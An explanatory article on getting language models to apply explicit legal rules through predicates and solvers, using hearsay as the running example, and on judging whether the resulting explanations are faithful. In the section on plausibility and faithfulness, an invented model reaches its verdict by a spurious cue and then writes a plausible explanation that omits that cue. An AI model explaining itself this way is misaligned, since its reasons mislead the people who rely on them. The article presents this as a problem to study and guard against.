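# Making a language model apply explicit rules step by step, and checking its explanation

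## Rules, predicates and solvers: the background

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Given a written rule and a description of a case, it can state whether the rule covers the case and give reasons. Lawyers, insurers and the staff who screen patients for clinical trials make such decisions every day, and they usually need the reasons as much as the verdict because somebody may later have to defend it. One way to get both from a model is to make it work in fixed steps: find the relevant items in the text, decide which of the rule's conditions they meet, and only then derive the verdict. The steps leave a written record that a person can check, but it is much harder to determine whether that record describes what actually produced the verdict.

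### Applying a rule to a text

A rule here states the conditions under which a verdict holds. The standard example in work on this method is the American rule on hearsay. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern what US federal courts may admit as evidence, and Rule 801 defines hearsay as a statement that a person made when not testifying at the current trial or hearing, and that a party offers to prove that what the statement asserts is true. The statement can be spoken, written, or a gesture that the person meant as an assertion. Under Rule 802, hearsay is inadmissible unless a statute or another rule allows it.

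Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her brakes are failing, and a bystander later repeats the remark in court. The remark is hearsay if a party offers it to prove that the brakes were failing. It is not hearsay if the party offers it only to prove that the driver had notice of a possible fault, since she had notice whether or not the mechanic was right. Only the purpose differs between the two cases, so a search for words like "told" or "said" could not distinguish them.

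*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) gives legal practitioners' test for hearsay as three questions: was there a statement, did someone make it outside court, and does a party introduce it to prove the truth of the matter asserted? A predicate is a condition written so that it is true or false of named items in a text. For example, the predicate "was made out of court" is true of the mechanic's remark. Evidence is hearsay only if all the predicates in the definition hold.

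*Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) illustrates its method with a harder item from LegalBench, a collection of legal tests for language models (Guha et al., 2023). The issue is whether Martin punched James, and the evidence is that Martin smiled and nodded when an officer at the scene asked him if he had. The nod meets every condition in the definition of hearsay. It is an assertion because it answers a direct question, it was made at the scene rather than in court, and it is being used to prove that Martin threw the punch.

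Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it against that party. This applies to the nod if Martin is the defendant and James's side offers it. Kim and colleagues deliberately leave out such complications, as LegalBench did, and test only the core definition. An answer therefore counts as correct in these experiments if it is correct under that definition. The full rule also changes over time. An amendment that the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ordered in April 2026 takes effect on 1 December 2026. It leaves the core definition unchanged but widens the exclusion for a witness's earlier inconsistent statements by dropping the requirement that the witness made them under penalty of perjury.

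### Programs that cannot read and models that waver

Programs have applied explicit rules for decades. A rule-based program stores the rule as formal statements, takes in facts in the same form, and works out what follows. The same facts give the same verdict every time, and the program can list each step. But it cannot work directly from the sentence about Martin. Somebody first has to decide that a smile and a nod amount to a statement and enter that as a fact. Translating a text or a rule into logical statements is called formalisation. It is slow for legal texts, partly because many legal concepts have deliberately vague boundaries.

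Language models apply the same rule differently from one occasion to the next. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, on 500 conversations between people and AI systems. The models judged whether the AI's conduct broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its own models, seeing each rule alone in one setting and all 57 together in the other. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, the rate of reported violations differed significantly between the two settings, and the models were almost always more lenient when they saw the whole set. In one conversation, an AI system told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against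 giving regulated advice, but not when it saw that rule with the other 56.

The gap grew with the number of rules. With two rules, the verdict on the set contradicted the separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, and with all 57 rules it did so in 40% to 80%. These figures measure only consistency, since no answer key exists for such rules. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that reading one provision in light of the provisions around it is respectable legal practice. But courts do this openly, while the models do it without telling whoever wrote the rules.

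Models' answers also depend on how a question is worded. Kim and colleagues kept the facts of each case fixed, including in hearsay items, and rephrased the question to suggest one answer or the other, in plain and negated forms. Nine open models averaged 52% to 61% on the yes/no questions, and none answered every version of any case correctly. That standard is severe, because each case had more than fifty versions and the models had to answer within eight tokens (word fragments), with no room for reasoning. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, small by the standards of late 2026, and the averages combine law with medicine and finance. The result is good evidence that quick answers depend on phrasing, but weaker evidence about a strong model with time to reason.

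*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), by contrast, reports that models applying set rules barely changed their decisions when the case was presented with an emotional story, and estimates that humans are roughly a hundred times more susceptible. It also acknowledges that models are brittle to changes of wording. Together with the other two experiments, this suggests that models are inconsistent in specific ways, with phrasing and neighbouring rules shifting their verdicts while emotional stories may not.

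### Prompting and solvers

Much of the work on rule application consists of changing the prompt, which is the text a user gives a model. Few-shot prompting supplies a few solved examples and requires no reasoning steps. In Sadowski and Chudziak's hearsay test, the model saw four items with their answers and then a new one. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, often because the prompt contains worked reasoning or an instruction to think step by step. The model still chooses its own steps, whereas structured prompting fixes the steps and the form of each step's output. A structured prompt for hearsay might require the model to name the statement, mark each predicate true or false with a reason, and then give the verdict.

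Requiring a model to write a judgment on every rule before its overall verdict does not by itself make it consistent. When Liao and colleagues did this with six models, three became more consistent than with a plain prompt and two became less so.

A more drastic change is to take the last step, applying the rule, away from the model and give it to a solver. A solver is a program that derives a verdict from formal statements by fixed logical rules. Systems that join a neural network, such as a language model, to a solver are called neural-symbolic, and they are useful because each part can do what the other does badly. The model handles extraction, which means finding the items in the text and determining which predicates hold of them. The solver then applies the rule to the resulting list.

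The rule can be applied in two ways. In the first, the model applies it in words. It writes that the nod was a statement, that it happened out of court and that it serves to prove the punch, and then it writes "hearsay". Nothing guarantees that this verdict agrees with the findings before it. In the second, the model stops after the predicates and the solver computes the verdict, which has to follow from them. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) treats this difference as the important one, because a technique such as chain of thought mainly affects how a model words its reasoning, whereas a solver changes what does the reasoning.

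A solver guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the model's judgments. If the model wrongly marks the nod as mere body language, the solver will still derive "not hearsay". A result from Liao and colleagues also complicates the usual argument for solvers. When a model had to judge every rule in one response, its overall verdict almost always agreed with the judgments it had just written. The individual judgments had shifted, and the model makes those with or without a solver. However, the logic in that experiment was very simple, since one broken rule was enough for a violation. A solver could still help more when a rule has nested conditions.

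### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides which way a model errs. Researchers therefore report precision, the share of positive verdicts that are right, and recall, the share of true positives that the model found. Take 100 pieces of evidence, 40 of them hearsay. A model labels 50 as hearsay, and 30 of those labels are right. Its precision is 30/50, or 0.60. Its recall is 30/40, or 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

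F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

Its accuracy is 0.70, because it also correctly labelled 40 of the 60 items that were not hearsay. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two. A model that labelled everything hearsay would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.40, and its F1 would be 0.57, below the ordinary average of the two, 0.70.

### Four properties of an explained verdict

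None of these scores measures the quality of the explanation. When a verdict comes with an explanation, there are four questions to ask, and a good answer to one guarantees little about the others.

Whether a verdict is correct is a separate question from whether the reasoning is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the stated premises. "A nod is not a statement, hearsay requires a statement, so this is not hearsay" is a valid argument with a false premise and a wrong verdict. "It happened out of court, so it is hearsay" reaches the right verdict under the short definition, but the same argument would wrongly classify the mechanic's warning as hearsay. When Guha and colleagues had a law-trained expert grade explanations for LegalBench, they used two scores. One measured whether the explanation was free of errors in the facts, the rule, the logic and the outcome. The other measured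 whether it contained the inferences that lead from the facts to the conclusion. They added the second after finding that models often produced explanations that contained no mistakes but did little more than restate the rule.

The other two properties are plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define an explanation as plausible if it convinces people, and as faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. A faithful explanation can therefore describe reasoning that led to a wrong answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that even a plausible and objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

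Suppose a model has learned to label any item that mentions a police officer as hearsay, because most such items in its training data were. Given the item about Martin, it answers "hearsay". Asked for reasons, it writes that the nod was an assertion, that Martin made it out of court, and that it serves to prove the punch. The argument is valid, a law teacher would accept it as an application of the short definition, and the verdict matches the answer key. The explanation is still unfaithful, because it omits the mention of the officer, which led the model to its answer. If a party offered the nod only to show that Martin was conscious, the correct answer would be "not hearsay". The model would still answer "hearsay", and a reader who had trusted its first explanation would have no reason to expect the error.

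Jacovi and Goldberg give an example with higher stakes, in which a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation gives the program's real reasons. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) hypothesizes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, could work against faithful explanations. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how faithful an explanation is. They can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

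A solver makes part of the explanation faithful by construction, because it derives the verdict from the listed predicates. The extraction step has no such guarantee. In the invented case, the model could mark every predicate true because of the officer and attach a plausible reason to each. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* also objects that a solver applies criteria people built around what they find plausible, so the faithfulness may be superficial. This objection seems less serious for hearsay, where the human-built criteria are the law and a court wants the verdict to follow from them.

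Logicians also call a translation into formal language "faithful" if it keeps the meaning of the original text. A system can produce a faithful formalisation without giving a faithful explanation.

### From expert systems to structured decomposition

The earliest forerunners of the method are expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections, could show a doctor the rules behind its advice. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a logic program that encoded much of the British Nationality Act. A person had to supply the facts to both programs.

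Language models offered a way round that once they could manage several steps of reasoning. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting and showed that a few examples with the intermediate steps written out made large models much better at multi-step problems. Program-aided language models appeared the same year. In these, the model writes code and a computer runs it, and using a solver requires the same division of labour. By 2024 both methods had been adapted for rules or logic. Chain of Logic, by Sergio Servantez and colleagues, prompts a model to split a legal rule into separate logical steps and recombine them in words. Abhinav Lalwani and colleagues had a model translate ordinary text into formal logic, piece by piece, for a solver to check.

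Sadowski and Chudziak named this method structured decomposition in a September 2025 paper. The model finds the items and judges the predicates, and a solver applies the rule. On the LegalBench hearsay items, the method raised the F1 score of o1, an OpenAI model of December 2024, to 0.929, from 0.714 with few-shot prompting, which gives the model a few solved examples. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with the method than with few-shot prompting. Their follow-up paper of January 2026 expanded the test to eleven models and added two non-legal tasks: judging whether patients qualify for clinical trials and whether a scientific paper applies a given method to a given task.

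## Choosing a suitable task and writing the rule as predicates

Hearsay suits structured decomposition because a written definition determines the verdict and a reader can check the definition's conditions against a two-line description. Many tasks that look similar lack one of these features. In their January 2026 paper, Sadowski and Chudziak say a task must meet two requirements. A logical formula over the predicates must fully determine the verdict, and the predicates must be separate conditions that a model can extract from the text.

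### A task without a sufficient rule

They also ran the method on a task that fails to meet these conditions, diagnosing upper respiratory tract infection from a patient's symptoms and history. Symptoms make good predicates, but the diagnostic criteria do not determine the diagnosis. Structured decomposition scored an F1 of 0.145, compared with 0.979 for few-shot prompting. According to the paper, the model extracted the symptoms correctly, but the rule failed because the same symptoms can point to several illnesses. A doctor who sees a cough and a sore throat picks the most likely illness based on how common each one is and how often it causes those symptoms, which a list of necessary and sufficient conditions leaves out.

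The few-shot score of 0.979 complicates the explanation, because no method that used only the descriptions could have scored that high if many patients with identical descriptions had different diagnoses. The descriptions must have contained enough information to separate nearly all the cases, and the criteria in the rule did not capture that information. So the experiment shows that diagnostic criteria can be a poor substitute for a sufficient rule. Some other formula might still work, although it might be too long for anyone to write or check.

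Before writing a formula, anyone choosing a task can test the predicates by searching for two cases that match on every predicate but should get different verdicts. If they find such a pair, either the rule lacks a predicate or the task has no rule of this kind.

### The hearsay rule as a formula

Sadowski and Chudziak wrote the core definition of hearsay in 2025 as follows:

IsHearsay(s, l) ↔ IsStatement(s) ∧ OutOfCourt(s) ∧ ∃a (HasAssertion(s, a) ∧ IntroducedFor(s, l) ∧ ProvesTruth(s, l))

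The double arrow means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", and ∃a means "there is some a such that". The letter s stands for the act of communication, l for the disputed issue and a for the factual claim that the act conveys. In the example of Martin's nod, s is the nod, l is whether Martin punched James, and a is the claim that he did.

IsStatement(s) requires an act that someone meant as an assertion. It covers the nod but not a man opening his umbrella, even though the umbrella is evidence of rain. OutOfCourt(s) excludes testimony at the current trial or hearing. HasAssertion(s, a) links the act to a claim, and IntroducedFor(s, l) links it to the issue that a party wants to settle. ProvesTruth(s, l) is the hardest to apply, because it must distinguish using the mechanic's warning to prove that the brakes were faulty from using it to prove notice.

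But ProvesTruth takes only the statement and the issue, not the claim a, so the formula does not specify which claim the evidence is supposed to prove true. In one LegalBench item, a party tries to prove that Arthur knew English by offering the fact that Arthur told Bill, in English, that he thought Mary robbed the bank. Here s is Arthur's remark, l is whether he knew English, and a is the claim about Mary. The remark is a statement made out of court, it has an assertion, and the party introduces it on the issue of his English. It certainly proves that Arthur knew English, so if ProvesTruth is read as being about his English, every condition holds and the formula wrongly returns "hearsay". The formula returns the right answer only if the reader takes ProvesTruth to be about the claim about Mary.

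A small repair is to replace ProvesTruth(s, l) with OfferedToProve(s, a), which is true if the party offers statement s as evidence for claim a. The formula then requires the statement to assert the same claim that the party wants to prove with it. Nobody is offering Arthur's remark to prove that Mary robbed the bank, so the condition fails and the verdict is "not hearsay". The 2026 version of the rule kept the pairing of s and l but renamed the predicate provesTruthOfAssertion. The new name makes the intended meaning clearer to a model or a person reading it, but doesn't affect the solver's result.

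Some of the formula's predicates also add little. If an act counts as a statement only when someone meant it to assert a fact, HasAssertion adds almost nothing. IntroducedFor is nearly always true when an item begins by naming the issue, as the examples in both papers do. In the 2025 paper's worked example, the model justifies IntroducedFor by appealing to the truth of what the nod asserted, which ProvesTruth is meant to cover. This leaves roughly the three questions that Kim and colleagues took from legal practitioners, and the question about purpose decides many of the difficult cases.

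A formula can therefore look exact even when the decision depends on one vague predicate. Trial eligibility is a more extreme case. The task is to decide whether a statement about who may take part in a trial follows from the trial's criteria. The formula checks that there is a statement, that there are criteria, and that FollowsFromPremise holds between them, but FollowsFromPremise just restates the original question. Even if a solver applies this rule perfectly, its record will not show how the model got from the criteria to its answer, except for any reason the model wrote beside the predicate.

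### Wording a predicate

The model judges each predicate from a plain-language description, so its wording matters at least as much as the symbols. Sadowski and Chudziak warn that vague descriptions produce inconsistent extractions. They advise starting from the verdict, listing its necessary conditions, and working back to the items those conditions presuppose. Their descriptions state what makes a predicate true and then give cues. For example, the out-of-court predicate is true if the speaker made the statement outside the current trial or hearing, and the cues contrast "told his brother" with "testified in court".

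The cues can conflict with the definition. Suppose a witness testified in court last year in a different case. Under Rule 801 that testimony is an out-of-court statement, because the witness did not give it at the current trial. A model that relied on the cue instead of the definition would misclassify it. It helps to test each description on a few awkward cases like this before using it on real texts.

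A usable description of the predicate for a statement's purpose might read, "True if the party needs the claim in the statement to be true; false if the statement would serve the party equally well if the claim were false." For example, Arthur's remark shows that he knew English whether or not Mary robbed anyone. The model still has to use judgment, but a reviewer can now ask it a definite question and check the answer.

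Another approach is to split a condition into smaller ones. In *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2025) prefer fine-grained predicates joined by explicit rules. In one of their examples, an expense is deductible if it is a business expense and is ordinary and necessary. A reader who disagrees with the verdict can then see which part caused it. But each extra predicate is another chance to make a mistake. If a model judges each of five predicates correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right in only about 77% of cases. Splitting is worthwhile when the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

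### Open texture

"Ordinary and necessary" is still imprecise, and splitting it further may not fix that. Legal theorists call this open texture, meaning that a general term has clear cases but no sharp boundary. *Closing the Loop* (2026) illustrates it with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, which are in what Hart called the core of settled meaning. Toy cars, bicycles and a tank that serves as a war memorial fall in the "penumbra of doubt".

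Legislators use terms such as "reasonable", "fair" or "unconscionable" so that courts can decide case by case, and *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that nobody can break such terms down into well-defined factors. If so, a rule that depends on one of them does not fully meet the requirement for extractable predicates. *Closing the Loop* accepts that a legal argument may have no uniquely correct formalisation, but argues that people can interpret the law first and then formalise their interpretation. This seems right, but the formula then expresses only one interpretation, and the person who wrote it should record that choice as well.

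Past rulings can make the choice less arbitrary. *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025) prompts a model to extract judges' reasons from many rulings on whether a place counted as a "dwelling", then interpret the term from those reasons. A predicate description built this way is based on decided cases instead of the model's general sense of the word. It helps less with new kinds of cases, where penumbral disputes tend to arise, and a person should probably decide those.

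### Writing exceptions

The core definition of hearsay leaves out the exclusion for a party's own statement. To add it, one can extend the formula with a negative condition, where p is a party:

IsHearsay(s, l) ↔ Core(s, l) ∧ ¬∃p (MadeBy(s, p) ∧ OfferedAgainst(s, p))

Core stands for the conditions above, and ¬ means "not". The formula now returns "not hearsay" for Martin's nod when James's side offers it against Martin.

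Exceptions often have their own exceptions. Suppose the park bans vehicles unless they are ambulances, but still bans off-duty ambulances. A vehicle is then forbidden if it is not an ambulance or if it is an off-duty ambulance. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) identifies chains of the form "A unless B, unless C" as a pattern on which language models fail. It has a model write the rules, then compiles them into constraints for a solver.

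The traditional formal treatment is defeasible logic, in which a conclusion holds by default unless an exception overrides it. This is close to how people draft legislation, because a drafter can add an exception without rewriting the original rule. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses language models to translate Australia's telecommunications consumer protection code into a version of this logic that also represents obligations, permissions and prohibitions.

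Structured decomposition offers little here so far. *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* omits a full treatment of defeasible reasoning by design, and the three rules that Sadowski and Chudziak tested in 2026 are lists of conditions joined by "and". They say it is unknown whether the benefits extend to rules with negation. SWRL, the rule language they used in that study, accepts only conjunctions of positive conditions, so a rule's author cannot simply insert a "not".

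Their rule for scientific methods uses the usual workaround. A text may mention a method and a task together without applying one to the other, for example when it merely compares them. The formula excludes all such cases with a single predicate, NotExclRelation, which is true when the link between the two is not a comparison, a part-whole relation or one of several other excluded types. This keeps the formula simple, but the model must check the whole list of exclusions in one judgment, and the solver can't verify that it did.

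### When the text does not mention a fact

When a rule has a negative condition, its writer must decide how to treat missing information. Suppose a clinical trial excludes patients with known claustrophobia, and a patient's record does not mention it. Under the closed-world assumption, which databases and many logic programs use, anything not on record is false, so the exclusion doesn't apply and the patient passes. Under the open-world assumption, whether the patient has claustrophobia is unknown, and the program cannot conclude that the patient passes until someone finds out.

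Sadowski and Chudziak's 2026 system uses OWL, a web standard for describing classes and relations. OWL makes the open-world assumption, meaning it treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. Sadowski and Chudziak argue that this matters little for their tasks because a rule that joins positive conditions with "and" needs all of them, so a missing condition blocks the rule either way. They are right about when the rule applies, but the system then labels as "not hearsay" every item that the solver did not classify as hearsay, which is a closed-world inference. A text that doesn't mention where someone made a statement therefore gets the same label as one that places the statement in the courtroom.

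One reviewer of Sadowski and Chudziak's 2026 paper for the *Semantic Web* journal asked how the system handles missing or invented assertions. Another wondered whether the open-world assumption makes rules apply when the evidence is ambiguous. It can't here, because these rules don't apply when a condition is unknown. An invented assertion is more dangerous, because the solver accepts it under both the open-world and closed-world assumptions.

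The answer key may also follow its own convention. One eligibility item pairs criteria about organ function with a statement about a gene mutation that doesn't appear in the criteria. The statement neither follows from the criteria nor conflicts with them, but the dataset labels it a contradiction, so a system that answered "unknown" would be marked wrong. For practical use, it is safer to let the model mark a predicate true, false or not stated, and to decide for each exception whether "not stated" means the exception fails or a person should check it.

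### Asking for the opposite as well

In 2025, Sadowski and Chudziak tried a different remedy, called complementary predicates. The model must judge both IsOutOfCourt and IsInCourt, and likewise other pairs of opposites. They thought that confirmation bias leads models to find the conditions they are looking for and neglect contrary signs, and that asking for both judgments would force a choice. In 2026 they added that explicit negative judgments might help under the open-world assumption.

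With OpenAI's o1, F1 on hearsay rose from 0.784 to 0.929. The other five models had mixed results. The published scores fit a test set of 94 items, 41 of them hearsay, so the number of errors can be calculated from them. In the table, false alarms are items that the model wrongly labelled hearsay. Each pair of figures gives the result without and then with complementary predicates.

| Model | F1 | False alarms | Missed hearsay |
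|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.784 → 0.929 | 18 → 4 | 3 → 2 |
| o3-mini | 0.730 → 0.800 | 6 → 7 | 14 → 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.651 → 0.699 | 44 → 13 | 0 → 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.713 → 0.697 | 24 → 17 | 5 → 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.714 → 0.701 | 31 → 35 | 1 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.703 → 0.657 | 31 → 6 | 2 → 18 |

The paper reports an F1 of 0.867 for o3-mini with complementary predicates, but its reported precision of 0.821 and recall of 0.780 give an F1 of 0.800. There is still an improvement, but it is about half as large as the printed scores indicate.

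The counts partly support the explanation from confirmation bias. False alarms fell sharply for o1, Llama and GPT-4o mini, and somewhat for DeepSeek, but all of these except o1 also missed more real hearsay. GPT-4o mini avoided 25 false alarms and missed 16 more real cases. Complementary predicates appear to have made most models less likely to call something hearsay, even when it was. o3-mini improved only by missing fewer cases, which the theory does not predict. The paper suggests that models with stronger reasoning can handle the extra predicates while others reach a limit, and it recommends testing the technique on each model.

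Sadowski and Chudziak's larger experiment in 2026 had the opposite result. Across 33 pairs of model and task, average F1 fell from 79.8% without complementary predicates to 74.8% with them. It fell most on trial eligibility, from 74.5% to 64.1%, and less on hearsay (75.9% to 73.2%) and scientific methods (88.9% to 86.9%). Only seven of the 33 pairs improved. GPT-5.2 fell from 76.7% to 50.7% on eligibility, while Claude 4.5 Haiku rose from 58.3% to 72.9% on hearsay.

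The authors offer two explanations. The benefit may depend heavily on the model, and newer models may have less confirmation bias to correct, leaving only the drawback of having to judge more predicates. Both remain conjectures because the authors did not measure confirmation bias directly. The 2026 experiment also used a different solver and a new representation of the rules, so its results can't be strictly compared with those from 2025. The models again became more cautious. Average precision still rose slightly, from 79.4% to 81.2%, but recall fell from 84.7% to 74.2%, and this time the loss in recall outweighed the gain in precision.

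The added predicates do not appear in the rule. The expression given to the solver in the 2025 paper contains IsOutOfCourt but not IsInCourt, and the hearsay rule printed in the 2026 paper likewise has a condition for out-of-court statements but none for in-court ones. The 2026 paper places the extra predicates in the specifications that guide the model's extraction. As printed, the rule would still return "hearsay" if the model marked a statement as both in court and out of court and the other conditions held. The effect therefore comes from how the longer list of questions changes the model's answers rather than from logical inference over explicit negatives, so the open-world argument for complementary predicates does not apply to the hearsay rule. To use the pair as a check, an author would need to add a rule that flags any item with both marked true.

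### Who writes the rule

Computer scientists, not lawyers, wrote the 2025 hearsay predicates. Sadowski and Chudziak called their rules "expert-authored" in the January 2026 paper, but in the abstract of the version they later resubmitted, they described them as derived from authoritative rule sources. The journal's reviewers had asked whether experts or language models built the rules, how much work this took, and whether the authors knew the test items when they wrote the descriptions. The last question matters most for anyone relying on the scores, because descriptions tuned to the test items would score better on those items than on new texts.

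Writing a rule as predicates can take considerable work. In *MECE-Driven Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable Legal Inference*, Chien and Chang (2026) encoded Taiwan's criminal law on property offences as 79 legal elements, 94 crime definitions and 646 relations between them. Their system identified the applicable law in 76.62% of 325 real cases, compared with 62.77% for a model that only retrieved relevant passages. They traced many of the remaining errors to violations of the law's structure, such as confusion between levels of its hierarchy, rather than to misread words.

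Language models can draft the rules themselves. In *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak use one model-based component to extract concepts from US tax statutes and another to draft conditional rules. Further components merge the drafts, check them for consistency and write a program that calculates the tax. The system then runs training cases and revises the rules or the program until it gets every case right. Ordinary models using the result calculated the correct tax in 76.4% of cases on average, compared with 18.8% without it, while slower reasoning models reached 87.0% unaided. The experiment shows that a good set of rules helps a great deal with tax. It provides much less evidence of how reliably models can produce one, because the authors generated only one set and used it in every comparison.

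Repeated drafting addresses that problem. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) had each model encode two infertility coverages from a health insurance policy, five times each, guided by an expert's documentation, and then ran test claims through every version to see if it reached the right decision. Running test claims is a better check than reading the rules. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which evaluators judged 60% of GPT-4's formal representations of legislation to be at least as good as manual ones, but two representations can look equally good and decide cases differently.

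Vernie and Grabmair (2026) demonstrated this in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, using nine models and ten provisions of EU law. Each model wrote each provision as a tree of conditions joined by operators such as AND and OR. Another model matched conditions that meant the same thing across trees. A solver then searched each pair of trees for the smallest combinations of facts on which their verdicts differed. Trees that shared most of their structure still disagreed on many cases. The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement, a question that also divides legal commentators.

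The method relies on a model to match the conditions, and there is no answer key for checking the matches. Its output is still easy to use, because a model turns selected disagreements into short factual scenarios that a lawyer can decide. Anyone with a single rule can do something similar by having two people or two models write it independently and comparing the verdicts. For hearsay, a version with ProvesTruth(s, l) read literally and a version with OfferedToProve(s, a) would give different verdicts on Arthur's remark, which would reveal the gap in the formula before the model read any real cases.

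## Prompting the model to apply the rule in words

The simplest way to use a written rule is to put it in the prompt and let the model apply it and draw the conclusion. Some prompting schemes only name a general approach, while others require a separate answer for every condition, which gives a reviewer more to check. None of them guarantees that the explanation is faithful.

### Chain of Logic

Lawyers often divide a rule into its individual conditions, called elements, which are much like predicates. They decide each element and then combine the answers. *Chain of Logic* (Servantez, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) turns this method into a prompt.

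One of their test rules covers personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a defendant. A state's court has this power if the defendant lives in the state, or if the defendant has sufficient contacts with the state and the claim arises from those contacts. In one case, Dustin lives in Arizona and repairs computers in California, Oregon and Washington. On his way to a job in Washington, he and Laura have a car crash in Oregon, and she sues him there.

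The prompt contains one solved example that uses a different rule, followed by the new case. The method has six steps:

1. The user labels the rule, the facts and the issue.
2. The model copies each element out of the rule and gives it a letter. Here A is living in the state, B is having sufficient contacts with it, and C is the claim arising from those contacts.
3. The model writes down how the elements combine, in this case "A or (B and C)".
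4. The model turns each element into a question about the case, gives a reason and answers true or false.
5. The model puts the answers into the expression.
6. The model works out the result.

GPT-3.5 answered that A was false because Dustin lives in Arizona, B was true because he repairs computers in Oregon, and C was true because the crash happened in Oregon. The expression became "false or (true and true)", so the model concluded that the Oregon court had jurisdiction.

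A reviewer can compare the elements with the wording of the rule, check each answer against the facts and work out the last line by hand. Here the reviewer should probably question the answer to C, because Dustin was driving to a job in Washington and his Oregon repairs may have had nothing to do with the crash. With an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, the same model denied jurisdiction for that reason. Servantez and colleagues present the Chain of Logic output as a demonstration of their method, but a lawyer could still dispute its answer. The layout shows that the case depends on C, so the lawyer would know which line to dispute.

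The solved example uses a different rule, so the model must find the elements and the expression itself. This suits people who have many rules and no time to write each one as predicates. Someone who has already written the formula can supply steps 2 and 3, which removes two places where the model could make a mistake.

The published results are out of date, since all four models are from 2023 or earlier. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three rules from LegalBench. The first three prompts contained no solved example. In self-ask, the model asks and answers follow-up questions before it gives a verdict.

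| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, facts and question only | 76.3 | 90.4 | 74.2 | 60.8 |
| "Issue, rule, application, conclusion" | 57.2 | 90.6 | 65.3 | 62.8 |
| Legal syllogism | 75.5 | 90.1 | 58.4 | 52.2 |
| One example with its answer | 72.6 | 88.6 | 65.1 | 45.5 |
| Chain of thought | 70.1 | 89.1 | 71.8 | 46.4 |
| Self-ask | 68.2 | 86.3 | 67.5 | 46.5 |
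| Chain of Logic | 87.0 | 92.3 | 74.6 | 63.1 |

Chain of Logic scored highest with every model, but only GPT-3.5 gained much. Its largest gain was on diversity jurisdiction, which lets a federal court hear a state-law dispute if no plaintiff comes from the same state as any defendant and more than $75,000 is at stake. The harder versions of this task require adding up several claims. Chain of Logic beat the next-best prompt by 36 points on one of them, but got only 61.7% of cases right on the hardest.

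GPT-4's gain from Chain of Logic nearly disappears when each rule is considered separately. On personal jurisdiction, GPT-4 got 45 of 50 cases right with Chain of Logic and 43 with the best alternative. On diversity jurisdiction, it got 94.3% right with Chain of Logic and 94.2% with the best alternative. On the third rule, it got all 54 cases right when given only the rule, facts and question, but only 50 with Chain of Logic.

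That third rule defines a J.Crew blocker, a clause in a loan agreement that limits the borrower's ability to move intellectual property into subsidiaries. The rule's text uses "and" to join a ban on some transfers to a requirement of lenders' consent for others, but the paper's description of the task uses "or". A model that wrote "A and B" would reject a clause containing only one of them, which a looser reading of the rule might accept. This could explain GPT-4's errors, although GPT-3.5 did better on the same rule with Chain of Logic than without it.

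Servantez and colleagues also removed one step at a time, using GPT-3.5 on personal jurisdiction. Accuracy fell by 49.3 points without the questions about each element, by 25.9 without the labels on the rule, facts and issue, by 14.8 without the expression, and by 12.9 without the list of elements. Removing each of the last two steps lowered it by only 5.5 and 3.7 points respectively. These figures can't be exact, because with 50 cases every drop should be a multiple of two points, and none is. If the ranking is right, most of the benefit came from splitting up the rule and answering the parts, and GPT-3.5 could usually combine the answers without writing out how.

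### Prompts based on legal writing

Law students learn to arrange an answer as issue, rule, application and conclusion. In 2022 Fangyi Yu and colleagues added one line to a prompt naming these four parts. In 2023 Cong Jiang and Xiaolei Yang published a prompt that defines a legal syllogism and instructs the model to use one, with the rule as the first premise and the facts as the second. Neither prompt requires a separate answer for each condition of the rule, so the reviewer gets a paragraph of legal prose that may not cover them all.

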